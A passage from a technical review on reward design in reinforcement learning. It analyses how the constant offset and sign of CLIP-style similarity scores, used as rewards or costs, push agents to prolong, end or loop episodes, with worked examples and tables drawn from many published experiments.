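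Later evidence supports Kostrikov and colleagues. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) tested the same formulas on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games with episodes of varying length, and on simulated robots with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps. The mixed formula, ln D − ln(1 − D), did slightly better than −ln(1 − D) on the robots, but both it and ln D did poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think that mostly negative rewards encouraged the agents to end their games early. They also measured the mixed formula's values during training on one game and found that many lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. The agents in those measurements were trained with two other formulas, so the values are only indirect evidence of what an agent trained with the mixed formula would receive.

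A formula that can produce both signs is therefore unbiased only if the agent receives both positive and negative rewards, each in the right places. For a discriminator, that depends on how far training has progressed.

### Rewards given by people

People who give rewards by hand produce the same fault. Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents whose only feedback came from a person pressing one key for +1 and another for −1, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of those trainers were teaching Tetris to agents that could not clear even ten lines a game.

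Knox and Stone predicted that such generosity would create "positive circuits", loops of behaviour whose rewards add up to more than zero. To test this, they trained new agents on 19 frozen models of human reward, learned from people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. They used discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the hilltop within the limit of 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the models led to the same failure. With every model, agents collected more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though they were failing at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were repeating loops of behaviour.

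The 19 people had trained agents that maximized only the next reward, and they might have rewarded an agent differently if it also took later rewards into account. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train agents live on a grid of 30 cells, with the discount factor γ set beforehand. Success again fell as γ rose. Some trainers adapted, and with γ at 0.99 or above most of them punished more than they rewarded. Even so, 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

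Knox and Stone then sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, instead of ending the episode, so reaching the goal no longer cut off later rewards. With this change, γ = 0.99 now gave the highest rate of full success. In another experiment, they put a pit closer to the start than the goal was. At γ = 0.99, agents whose task continued after the goal or the pit again did better than agents whose episodes ended there.

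They rejected the simpler fix of making every reward negative, because it works only if the designer knows in advance that every way an episode can end is a success.

Making the task continue did not help every learning algorithm. One version mostly updated its estimates for cells near the agent, and all estimates started at zero. Positive rewards raised the estimates for familiar cells, unvisited cells stayed at zero, and the agent kept returning to where it had already been. It reached the goal much less often than an agent that updated all cells equally. Knox and Stone suspect the positive rewards caused this, even though the offset doesn't affect which policy is best in a continuing task.

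### What carries over to similarity scores

The mountain-car experiment is the closest of these to training with CLIP, because its reward models stayed fixed while the agents learned. A CLIP score is also fixed, in that a given frame and sentence always get the same number. A discriminator, however, keeps training, so the reward for an action changes with the agent's behaviour.

In principle, that change discourages looping. If the agent in the three-state example turns back n times before finishing, the goal step becomes rarer in its data, and a fully retrained discriminator raises that step's reward to ln(n + 2). But with γ = 0.99, finishing is worth more than another loop only when the goal step earns more than about 34.5, which would take around 10¹⁵ loops. So survival bias can persist even when the reward changes during training, and an agent trained on CLIP scores lacks even this weak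 correction because its reward is fixed.

The early negative phase of the mixed formula carries over less directly to CLIP scores. A discriminator's predictions become less certain as the agent improves, and if the agent copies the expert perfectly, D settles at 0.5 and the mixed reward at zero. CLIP doesn't adjust in this way, so if an offset makes the score of clumsy walking negative, the score stays negative until the robot produces frames that match the sentence better.

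CLIP scores fall in a narrow band, so the constant-reward rows of the MiniGrid table are a better guide to their effect than the rows for a trained discriminator. Under ln D, the penalty for a single bad action can be as large as for ten ordinary ones. Under s − 1, scores between 0.20 and 0.30 give every frame a reward between −0.80 and −0.70, so an episode's total penalty depends almost entirely on its length. An agent with this reward would probably behave much like the one that received −0.69 at every step, which found the exit in Empty but never opened the two doors in the right order. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since none of these experiments used an image-text model.

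DAC's remedy can't be applied unchanged to CLIP rewards. DAC's discriminator can learn a reward for the absorbing state because the expert's episodes include examples of how a run should end. CLIP rewards are not learned from demonstrations, and the absorbing state has no image to score, so the designer has to set its reward another way.

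## Which conversions have researchers used, and what does each encourage?

Several teams that train agents on similarity scores run every episode to a fixed length, which avoids having to decide what an agent should receive after an episode ends. Their experiments therefore don't show what their rewards would encourage if the agent could finish or fail early, but we can estimate this using the walking robot example. As before, FINISH means going through the door, STALL means never going through it, CRASH means falling at once, and γ is 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

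### The raw cosine

Rocamonde and colleagues use the cosine similarity itself as the reward, r = s, in their main experiments. Because this reward is usually positive, an agent that could end its episodes early would gain more reward by prolonging them.

Besides the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents on two standard test problems. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and the episode normally ends when the pole tips over. MountainCar is a version of the car-in-a-valley task that Knox and Stone used, and its episodes normally end when the car reaches a flag on the hilltop. Rocamonde and colleagues removed both endings because an ending leaks information about the task. With the usual ending, they write, "any positive reward function will lead to the agent solving the CartPole task". They don't report an experiment testing this claim, although the Hopper agent that learned to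 stay up from a constant reward of 0.69 comes close to testing it. Their CartPole agent succeeded with training episodes of exactly 200 steps, whether or not the pole fell, so it must have learned to balance the pole from the pictures alone.

In MountainCar, survival bias would keep the car away from the flag if reaching it ended the episode. Rocamonde and colleagues made the flag an absorbing state, so that nothing the car did after arriving could affect its estimated return. Unlike the imaginary absorbing state with a reward of zero, this one still has an image that can be scored. If the simulator keeps scoring that image, the car earns the high score at every remaining step, and survival bias no longer keeps it away from the flag.

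The humanoid's episodes always lasted 100 steps, so the best policy would have been the same with a reward of s − 1 as with s. The robot's success at kneeling is therefore evidence about how CLIP ranks poses, but it doesn't show that the raw cosine is safe in tasks where episodes can end early.

### Adding a baseline sentence

Rocamonde and colleagues also propose a formula with a second sentence that describes the scene in its neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let u be the embedding of the picture, g that of the task sentence and n that of the neutral sentence, all with length 1. The reward is

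r = 1 − ½‖α·proj(u) + (1 − α)·u − g‖²

where proj(u) is the point closest to u on the straight line through n and g, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The line represents the change from the neutral scene to the goal. Projecting onto it discards features of the picture that have nothing to do with that change.

At α = 0 the projection drops out. Half the squared distance between u and g is 1 − s, so the formula becomes the cosine:

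r = 1 − ½‖u − g‖² = 1 − (1 − s) = s

For other values of α, split the arrow from g to u into a part of length p along the line and a part of length q at right angles to it. The projection keeps the first part and removes the second, so the mixture leaves p alone and shrinks q by a factor of 1 − α:

r = 1 − ½p² − ½(1 − α)²q²

Raising α therefore never lowers the reward. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate cones, so q is large for every picture, and most of the increase in reward is the same for all of them. In practice, α changes the offset as well as filtering the picture.

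Suppose the two sentences have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and every picture scores 0.25 against the neutral one. The rewards for a poor and a good match are then:

| α | Reward at s = 0.20 | Reward at s = 0.30 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The good picture's reward more than triples while the gap between the pictures halves, so survival bias would become stronger. At α = 1, even the worst possible picture in this example would get a reward above 0.13, because p can't exceed about 1.32.

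None of this affected the best policy in the fixed-length experiments. In MountainCar with realistic textures, larger values of α made the reward follow the slope of the hill. For kneeling, a nonzero α brought the reward closer to human labels, as measured by EPIC distance, which ignores constant offsets. On three humanoid poses that the agent had failed to learn with the raw cosine, α = 0.2 made little difference and larger values worsened the results.

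### A yes-or-no reward from several goals

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compare the picture with a whole list of goals. For the current goal l they compute

p = exp(s_l/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ)

where the sum runs over all goals k on the list, including l, and τ sets how sharply p responds to differences between the scores. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. As in CLIP's training objective, only differences between scores count, so the narrow positive band no longer matters. With ten goals and τ at 0.01, p is 0.1 if all the scores are equal and 0.94 if the current goal scores 0.05 higher than the other nine.

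The episode ends at a time limit or as soon as the reward is 1, so success, as measured by CLIP, ends the episode. An agent can earn at most one point, and discounting makes an earlier point worth more. For the robot, FINISH returns γ¹⁹, or 0.83, and both STALL and CRASH return 0. This conversion rewards finishing quickly and gives no reason to fail or delay.

That result depends on ending the episode at the first reward of 1. Suppose instead that only reaching the real doorway ended the episode, and the CLIP-based reward was already 1 one step before it. The robot could then stand on that spot and collect a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of about 83. Under Baumli and colleagues' rule, the first reward of 1 ends the episode, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

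The rule doesn't protect against false positives. If the score for a wrong image exceeds the threshold, the agent receives the full reward and the episode ends before it can do the real task. Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android device. The CLIP reward overstated the true success rate, but the two rose together, and they saw no case in which the true reward fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. The rule also gives the agent no guidance until a score first exceeds the threshold.

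### Subtracting the chance level

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained MineCLIP, a version of CLIP for the video game Minecraft that compares a sentence with the latest 16 frames. MineCLIP also gives a probability P that the frames match the goal rather than one of several other sentences. Fan and colleagues tested two ways of rewarding a high probability:

- Direct-Naive uses r = P.
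- Direct uses r = max(P − 1/N, 0), where N is the number of sentences, so that 1/N is the probability from random guessing.

With four sentences, Direct-Naive gives an agent about 0.25 per step for frames that match no sentence in particular. Over an endless episode, this adds up to a discounted return of 25, the same as STALL gets under the raw cosine. Direct gives zero reward for these frames, so they are worth the same as the absorbing state.

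The percentages of successful episodes on four animal tasks were:

| Task | Direct | Direct-Naive |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 |

The improvement is what one would expect if Direct-Naive rewards agents for doing nothing useful, but the comparison changes two things at once. Direct lowers the offset and sets every value below chance to zero, which removes noise, the reason Fan and colleagues give for doing it. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points for milking.

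Direct is never negative, so it gives the agent no reason to fail, but it still rewards waiting near the goal. An agent standing beside a cow with P at 0.9 earns 0.65 per step. If milking the cow ended the episode, the agent would need a bonus of more than 64 to prefer milking to standing there for ever. Fan and colleagues add a success reward in these tasks. Their hand-written comparison rewards used a success bonus of 200, which would be enough.

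Later systems handle background scores differently. *MARVL* (2026) describes robots that accumulate small positive scores from irrelevant actions instead of making progress. It takes a threshold θ from the scores of the first 10,000 steps and uses the reward

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(s − θ)))

where κ sets how steep the curve is. This pushes scores well below the threshold towards 0 and scores well above it towards 1, but a frame exactly at the threshold still earns 0.5. The reward is always positive, so some survival bias remains.

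*VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses the same MineCLIP model but takes its raw match score, before any conversion to a probability. This score has no fixed range or natural zero. The reward is 0 until the system has stored 16 frames, so if the scores were mostly negative, an agent able to end the episode within its first 15 steps could avoid them altogether. Mostly positive scores would give the agent a reason to keep the episode going.

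### One score at the end of the episode

In *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the agent receives 0 at every step of a 128-step episode except the last. A model called S3D then embeds a video of the whole episode, shortened to 32 frames, and the reward is the dot product of that embedding with the embedding of a task description or a demonstration video. Sontakke and colleagues don't divide by the lengths of the embeddings, so the reward isn't limited to the range from −1 to 1.

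The agent gets only one score, at the end of the episode, so it can't accumulate an offset. If it could choose when the episode ended, however, discounting could still produce termination bias, even with positive scores. Suppose a video of the successful walk scores 0.25 and a video of the fall scores 0.20. FINISH then returns 0.25 × γ¹⁹, or 0.207, and CRASH returns 0.20. If the walk took 24 steps or more, discounting would make CRASH the better plan. If all the scores were negative, the agent would do best to delay the ending for as long as possible.

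In simulated robot-arm tasks, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) also gives its reward only at the end of the episode. It turns off early termination for almost the same reason as Rocamonde and colleagues: early endings would leak information about success to the agent.

### Subtracting a second score

Another way to remove the common offset is to score the same picture against two descriptions. *VLM-RL* (2024) does this for a simulated car:

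x = 0.5 × s(desired) − 0.5 × s(undesired)

The desired description is of a clear road without accidents, and the undesired one is of two cars that have collided. If both cosines are near 0.25, most of the offset cancels and x is close to zero, so its sign depends on small differences between the two sentences. With the smallest CLIP version tested, x stayed around −0.02 even through a side collision. The largest version's lowest value in the same collision was −0.14. An endless drive at −0.02 per step would return −2, so an agent rewarded with x would do better to crash at once, even if the crash frame scored −0.14.

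The designers avoid this by limiting x to the range from −0.03 to 0 and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1:

y = (x + 0.03) / 0.03

A value of −0.02 becomes 0.33. The car's target speed is y times the maximum speed, and its reward is higher the closer it drives to that target. A parked car therefore gets no reward when the road looks clear and y is 1, but gets the highest reward when y is 0. The designers multiply this speed term by three others, for the car's position in the lane, its direction and its steadiness, each between 0 and 1.

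The combined reward is never negative, which suits the task. An episode ends early if the car hits something, strays more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane, or drives below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds. When the car reaches a destination, it immediately gets a new route, and the episode continues until it has driven 3,000 metres. Survival bias therefore mostly encourages the car to drive safely. In tests the car completed 93 per cent of its routes, compared with 75 per cent when the reward used only the desired description.

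The same experiments included three earlier conversions, adapted to give a reward for every frame. Agents averaged 0.31 km/h with Baumli and colleagues' yes-or-no reward, 0.47 km/h with a per-frame cosine labelled RoboCLIP, and 0.15 km/h with the goal-baseline method. *VLM-RL* attributes these low speeds to the lack of a single goal picture for CLIP to recognise in driving. Survival bias could also explain part of the result, since a car that barely moves seldom crashes and keeps collecting positive scores. The yes-or-no reward was no longer protected against this bias, because a reward of 1 no longer ended the episode. But agents that received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise hardly moved either, and there was no control with a constant positive reward, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

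Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, subtract the picture's similarity to the first picture of the episode:

Φ = 0.7 × s(goal) − 0.3 × s(first picture)

The first picture has a similarity of 1 with itself, so an episode with a starting goal score of 0.25 begins at Φ = −0.125. If the goal score rises to 0.30, Φ stays negative until the similarity to the first picture falls below 0.7. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows either Φ or its change as the basic reward, and Φ itself would often be negative. The formula also includes a bonus that grows as Φ approaches 0.7, but this bonus would be close to zero with ordinary CLIP scores. They add the result to hand-written rewards, so its sign doesn't determine the sign of the total.

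### Rewarding progress instead of a high score

Fan and colleagues found that when the target was a stationary object, such as a portal, Direct could teach the agent to stare at it without moving closer. For these tasks, they instead rewarded the change in probability from one step to the next. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 also reward progress, but they define it in different ways, and the differences matter when episodes can end early.

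To compare them, suppose the robot's score rises evenly from 0.20 to 0.30 over the 20 steps to the door, and that the fall scores 0.20. Let s be the score before a step, s′ the score after it, and d = 0.30 − s the distance still to go. STALL now means walking 19 steps and then staying in front of the door, rocking back and forth if that earns more.

| Reward for a step | FINISH | STALL | CRASH |
|---|---|---|---|
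| s′ − s | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0 |
| γs′ − s | 0.045 | −0.200 | −0.002 |
| d − γd′ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| s′ − s if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.091 | 0.292 | 0 |
| 1 for each new best score, otherwise 0 | 18.2 | 17.4 | 0 |

Fan and colleagues use the plain change in score, s′ − s. Any constant in the score cancels, so the robot no longer earns anything by standing still. But it also earns almost nothing by going through the door, since it has already collected 19 of the 20 small increases. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic trap" for the wider problem of agents pursuing well-rewarded intermediate steps at the expense of the task. Their progress reward is intended to leave the best policy unchanged.

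*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the discounted change, γs′ − s, for agents that work through text. The score s comes from a language model that judges which milestone the agent has reached, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than from a cosine. An agent that stands still loses (1 − γ) times its current value at each step, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a mild discouragement of interaction that doesn't advance the task. Because of this loss, the offset no longer cancels completely. With CLIP scores that start at 0.20, falling at once would be better than a walk of more than 41 steps. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem because their scale starts at 0 and they add a reward for success.

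*TimeRewarder* (2025) derives its reward from a similar formula, d − γd′, where d and d′ are the distances left to the goal before and after a step. This reverses the effect of standing still. A robot that stays at distance d earns (1 − γ)d at every step, so it earns more the further it is from the door. If it never leaves its starting place, its discounted rewards over an endless episode add up to 0.10, exactly as much as it would earn by finishing.

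*Dejavu* (2025) compares the robot's next image with one retrieved from past experience. It warns that with a raw cosine reward, the robot could find a similar-looking pose and keep "vibrating in place", so it rewards only increases in similarity. On its own, this rule would still reward rocking back and forth, because the robot gains reward each time it moves forward and loses none when it moves back. In the table, rocking in front of the door earns about three times as much as going through it. *Dejavu* also includes terms that discourage idling and slow completion, which could offset this.

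*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closes that loophole by tracking the robot's best progress so far. A model matches the robot's recent frames to a video of one successful run. The robot earns 1 when the model confidently matches those frames to a later point in the video than ever before, and 0 otherwise, so repeating a stretch earns nothing. A small distortion remains because a large advance earns the same reward as a small one. The robot can therefore earn more by passing through every stage than by skipping some.

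Yang and colleagues compared this reward with the raw similarity to the video on nine simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs for each, and the raw similarity did worse. The agents also received a signal for task success. The raw version lacked both the confidence check and the progress rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. In one pair of cloth-folding runs, the failed run earned half as much as the successful one with the check and 1.89 times as much without it.

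### The conversions side by side

| Conversion | Reward | Usual sign | Endings and added task rewards in the experiments | Expected effect if episodes can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine (Rocamonde and colleagues) | s | positive | fixed length; absorbing goal in MountainCar | prolong the episode |
| Goal-baseline (Rocamonde and colleagues) | 1 − ½p² − ½(1 − α)²q² | positive, nearer 1 as α rises | as above | prolong the episode, more strongly |
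| Several goals and a threshold (Baumli and colleagues) | 1 if p > β, otherwise 0 | zero or positive | ends at the first 1 or at a time limit | finish soon |
| MineCLIP Direct (Fan and colleagues) | max(P − 1/N, 0) | zero or positive | success reward added; sheep hunt ends when the agent kills any animal | wait near the goal unless the success reward is large |
| MineCLIP change (Fan and colleagues) | P′ − P | mixed | no programmed test of success | approach the goal, with little reason to finish |
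| RoboCLIP (Sontakke and colleagues) | dot product at the last step, otherwise 0 | depends on the embeddings | fixed length of 128 steps | end soon if scores are positive, delay if negative |
| Two descriptions (*VLM-RL*) | speed term × three driving terms | zero or positive | ends on a collision, on leaving the lane, when stuck or after 3,000 metres; task reward added | prolong the episode, which mostly suits driving |
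| Discounted progress (Zhao and colleagues) | γΦ′ − Φ | mixed; slightly negative when standing still | success reward at the end | avoid standing still; quit early if Φ starts well above 0 and the task is long |
| New best progress (Yang and colleagues) | 1 for a new best, otherwise 0 | zero or positive | success signal added | keep advancing, with no gain from loops |

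## What changes when the text describes something to avoid?

Most of the conversions above score a picture against a description of success, but in some tasks failure is easier to describe. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, argue that "drive safely" doesn't correspond to any particular picture because there are countless ways to do it, whereas a collision is easy to picture. So they train a simulated car on the similarity between its current situation and a description of a collision.

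When the text describes something to avoid, such as "a collision", the similarity score s can be used directly as a cost, because a higher score means a worse situation. A designer can turn it into a reward by using −s or 1 − s, which rank all states identically but differ by an offset of 1. If the text described the goal instead, 1 − s would be a cost.

### When a crash ends the episode

Suppose that ordinary driving scores 0.20 against "a collision", the frame of a crash scores 0.30, and a crash ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

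| Reward | Ordinary step | Crash step | Return for driving on for ever | Return for crashing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −s | −0.20 | −0.30 | −20 | −0.30 |
| 1 − s | 0.80 | 0.70 | 80 | 0.70 |

With −s as the reward, the car gets its highest return by crashing as soon as it can. Even if the crash frame scored 1, crashing at once would return −1, far better than the −20 from driving on. If the crash frame scored 0.30, ordinary driving would have to score below 0.003 per frame for driving on to be better.

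Under 1 − s, the car does best to keep driving. Any constant above about 0.199, added to −s, makes driving on better than crashing. The offset doesn't have to fall within a narrow window, as it did for the walking robot, because the car can end its episode only by crashing. If reaching a destination also ended the episode, 1 − s would discourage the car from arriving unless arrival earned a bonus of more than 79.2.

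The 1 in LORD's reward, 1 − s, is easy to omit when someone restates the method. *DriveMind* (2025), which describes several rewards for driving, writes LORD's reward as −s. In a simulator that ends the episode at a crash, that version would reward crashing early.

Ye and colleagues used the highway-env simulator, whose documentation, hosted by Farama, rules out negative rewards because a car that expects a negative return might crash on purpose to cut the episode short. The same note justifies rescaling rewards by stating that adding a constant to them doesn't change the best policy, but if that were true here, negative rewards would do no harm.

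### LORD and a constant reward

The car in highway-env drives among other vehicles on a road with several lanes, and the agent chooses its lane and speed. The reward at each step is 1 − s. Ye and colleagues tested three ways to compute s:

- **Image:** CLIP compares a picture of the road with "White car collides with a blue car."
- **Video:** S3D compares the latest 30 frames with the same sentence.
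- **Text:** A program uses the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles to write sentences such as "No foreseeable collision in 5s." SentenceBERT, a model that embeds sentences, compares them with "a collision is happening".

The paper's appendix sets a time limit of 60 seconds in training and 30 in testing, and leaves most of the simulator's other settings at their defaults. In the simulator code that Farama publishes, a crash terminates the episode and the time limit truncates it. Leaving the road does neither by default, so the car can end an episode early only by crashing.

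In the example above, a crash frame earns 0.10 less than an ordinary frame, but the crash also ends the drive, so the car loses future rewards worth 79.2. Nearly all of the incentive to avoid a crash comes from losing those future rewards, so a constant reward would provide almost the same incentive. For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained an agent that received 0.2 at every step. They trained all the agents in one traffic setting and tested them in that setting and two denser ones. The table gives the percentage of test drives in which the car survived to the time limit.

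| Reward | Training traffic | Denser traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.2 | 100 | 88.24 | 52.94 |
| 1 − s, image | 100 | 88.24 | 64.71 |
| 1 − s, video | 100 | 88.24 | 82.35 |
| 1 − s, text | 100 | 94.12 | 58.82 |

In the training traffic, a constant reward was enough for a perfect success rate, so only the denser settings can show whether the similarity score helped. The evidence from them is thin. Each percentage comes from 17 test drives, so a single drive changes the success rate by 5.88 percentage points. In the densest traffic, the constant-reward car survived 9 drives, the text version 10, the image version 11 and the video version 14.

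A lead of one or two drives could easily be luck. If the video version were no better than the constant reward, a difference of five drives or more would still arise about 14 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Ye and colleagues used a fixed list of random seeds, so the versions probably faced the same traffic, which would allow a drive-by-drive comparison. But even if the video version survived every drive that the constant-reward car survived, plus five more, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Reliably detecting a 12-point lead like the image version's would require roughly 270 drives per reward.

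The 17 drives also don't measure how much the results would change if the agents were retrained. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) trained two independent sets of agents with the same settings in another driving simulator. The share of test drives with very high collision costs differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points between the two sets.

The distances in LORD's results suggest that the score may have had some effect. All four cars survived every drive in the training traffic, but the constant-reward car averaged 20.3 metres per second, close to its lowest target speed of 20, while the image, text and video versions averaged 23.1, 22.7 and 21.0. A constant reward doesn't encourage speed, and driving slowly makes it easier to avoid the vehicle in front. The car's actions in highway-env didn't include stopping. In the earlier driving experiments with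 a desired and an undesired description, where the car could stop, an agent trained with LORD's reward averaged 0.08 km/h.

### Is it better to describe a collision than safe driving?

Ye and colleagues also trained agents with a description of the desired behaviour, such as "White car drives safely." For these agents the reward was the plain cosine, s. In the densest traffic, the success rates were:

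| Version | Collision description, 1 − s | Safe-driving description, s |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 64.71 | 29.41 |
| Video | 82.35 | 58.82 |
| Text | 58.82 | 23.53 |

Across the three traffic settings, the collision description did better in seven of nine comparisons and tied in the other two. This advantage is more consistent than the lead over the constant reward, and Ye and colleagues attribute it to using an undesired goal. However, the prompt, sign and offset all changed together, so the offset could explain part of the difference.

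If both descriptions score between 0.20 and 0.30, the reward is about 0.25 per step under s and about 0.75 under 1 − s. Both rewards favour survival, but they differ in how much survival an agent would give up for better scores. Without discounting, 40 steps at 0.30 give the same total reward under s as 60 steps at 0.20, so an agent could crash a third sooner without losing reward if its riskier driving happened to match the sentence better. Under 1 − s, the corresponding rewards are 0.80 and 0.70, and the better-scoring drive would have to last at least 52.5 steps to match 60 steps of the other.

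The constant-reward results fit this explanation. In the densest traffic, the constant reward did better than the safe-driving description in the image and text versions, so the "safely" scores may have led those agents towards riskier behaviour. A larger constant would have reduced the influence of such scores. But a misleading prompt alone could also have caused the poor results, and Ye and colleagues don't report the average scores needed to estimate how much the offsets differed.

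In the text version, the descriptions of the traffic always mention collisions, even when none is likely, and never mention safe driving. They therefore share more vocabulary with the collision description, which could affect both the average score and how well the score separates danger from safety.

An experiment that crossed the description with the offset could separate these causes. If both descriptions had an average score of 0.25, the rewards would be:

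| Description | Average reward 0.25 | Average reward 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | s | s + 0.5 |
| Collision | 0.5 − s | 1 − s |
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Ye and colleagues tested s and 1 − s, which differ in both description and offset. If s + 0.5 did as well as 1 − s, the offset would explain the advantage of 1 − s. If 0.5 − s did as well as 1 − s, and both did better than s + 0.5, the description would explain it. The sign has to change with the description, because rewarding similarity to a collision would encourage collisions. Separating the two explanations would also require several training runs per reward and far more than 17 test drives.

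### A cost with a budget

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the cost separate from the reward. The agent maximises its return while keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a budget d. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The multiplier λ rises when the agent is over budget and falls towards zero when it is under budget.

If the cost is a similarity score, its offset can use up the budget. Tetteh and Fleming scored frames from a simulated race track against descriptions of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and rescaled the cosine s to (s + 1)/2. The rescaled score averaged 0.624 per step, and episodes lasted 1,000 steps with a budget of 25. If they had simply added up these scores, the budget would have run out after about 40 steps, and the total would have reached 624. Even the raw cosine averaged about 0.25, which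 would have used up the budget in about 100 steps.

Careful driving would hardly help, because even if every frame had a cosine of only 0.20, the rescaled scores would still add up to 600. An agent that could end its episodes early would have to do so within about 41 steps to stay within the budget, even if it could only do so by crashing. If episodes had a fixed length, the agent could never meet the budget, and λ would keep rising until the cost overwhelmed the reward.

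A larger budget can work if all episodes have the same length. Suppose each safe frame has a cost of 0.60 and each dangerous frame has a cost of 0.65. Over 1,000 steps, an entirely safe drive has a total cost of 600 and an entirely dangerous one has a total of 650, so a budget of 625 separates them. But a dangerous drive that lasts only 500 steps has a total cost of 325, well within the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming avoided these problems by applying the budget to the simulator's own collision cost. The similarity score entered only the signal that updates λ:

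(C − d) + 0.01 × (m − 0.5)

Here C is the average collision cost per episode and m is the average danger score per step. Averaging keeps m from growing with episode length. But the reference level of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of zero, well below CLIP's average score on these frames. With m at 0.624, the second term is 0.00124, equivalent to lowering the budget from 25 to 24.99876. Tetteh and Fleming recalculated λ from their training records without this term, and λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

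Averaging also discards the order of the scores, so λ couldn't respond to a warning at a particular moment. In any case, Tetteh and Fleming found no such warning on the race track, where the danger scores tended to be lower in the 1 to 40 steps before contact with a barrier than on other contact-free steps.

### Counting only scores above a threshold

A threshold can keep safe steps from using up the budget. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, use the cost

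c = 1 if s > T, otherwise 0

where s is the cosine between a written rule and a written description of what the agent observes. One language model shortens the rule and another embeds both texts. The threshold T was 0.4 in a grid world with lava, water and grass, and 0.55 in a robot task. A safe step with a score of 0.3 costs nothing, however often the agent repeats it.

After Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding model on pairs of rules, the method detected 98.0 per cent of violations in one version of the grid world, and 89.8 per cent of the violations it flagged were real. The predicted cost was therefore about 9 per cent higher than the true cost, which is a small error compared with that of a score that assigns a cost at every step.

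A threshold doesn't remove termination bias completely, because an agent can still avoid future violations by ending the episode. In the grid world, an episode ended early only when the agent had collected all three objects. Lou and colleagues report that constrained agents collected them faster than an unconstrained agent, because shorter episodes gave them fewer chances to break the rule. An agent trained with the true costs did the same, so the similarity score didn't cause this. The incentive to finish early was useful there, but it would be harmful if the agent could also end an episode by failing.

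Whether a threshold works depends on how well the scores separate safe from unsafe states. Neece and colleagues scored roadwork pictures with CLIP. If those scores were normally distributed, a threshold of 0.21 would miss about 20 per cent of the matching pairs and flag about 23 per cent of the mismatched ones. At a similar false-alarm rate, a safe drive of 1,000 steps would accumulate a cost of about 230. Reducing false alarms to 25 per 1,000 steps would require a threshold of about 0.264, which would miss about 70 per cent of the matches.

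A yes-or-no cost also discards information about how close the agent is to danger. *ShieldVLA* (2026) compared graded danger scores from a vision-language model with a signal that changed only on collision. The collision signal led to lower success rates in three of four environments, including a navigation task where the rate was 31 per cent instead of 54. But in that task and one other, it also led to lower safety costs. A thresholded cosine could lose the same kind of detail, though the comparison didn't include one.

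One way to keep the detail is to set the penalty to max(s − T, 0), which is zero below the threshold T and rises gradually above it. Another is to use the score in a safety filter, which overrides actions predicted to lead to failure. *AnySafe* (2025) takes the cosine similarity between a predicted state and a forbidden one, and treats the predicted state as a failure only if the similarity exceeds a calibrated threshold. Such a filter doesn't need to sum similarity scores over an episode, so their offset doesn't accumulate.

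### A cost for planning a path

A path planner can use similarity scores without training an agent. It divides the ground into cells, gives each cell a cost, and chooses the path with the lowest total cost. Adding a positive offset to every cell's cost therefore penalizes longer paths.

Suppose clear ground scores 0.20 against "a hazard" and a hazardous cell scores 0.30. A direct path crosses nine clear cells and one hazardous cell, and a detour crosses 14 clear cells. With the raw score as the cost, the direct path totals 2.10 and the detour 2.80, so the planner sends the robot through the hazard. Even if the hazardous cell scored 1, the two paths would only tie. If every candidate path had the same number of cells, the offset would not change which path the planner chose.

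Reversing the sign of a score for desirable ground causes the opposite problem by making longer paths look better. If the cost is −s, where s measures similarity to "a clear path", every additional cell lowers the total cost, and a planner that allows loops can lower it forever.

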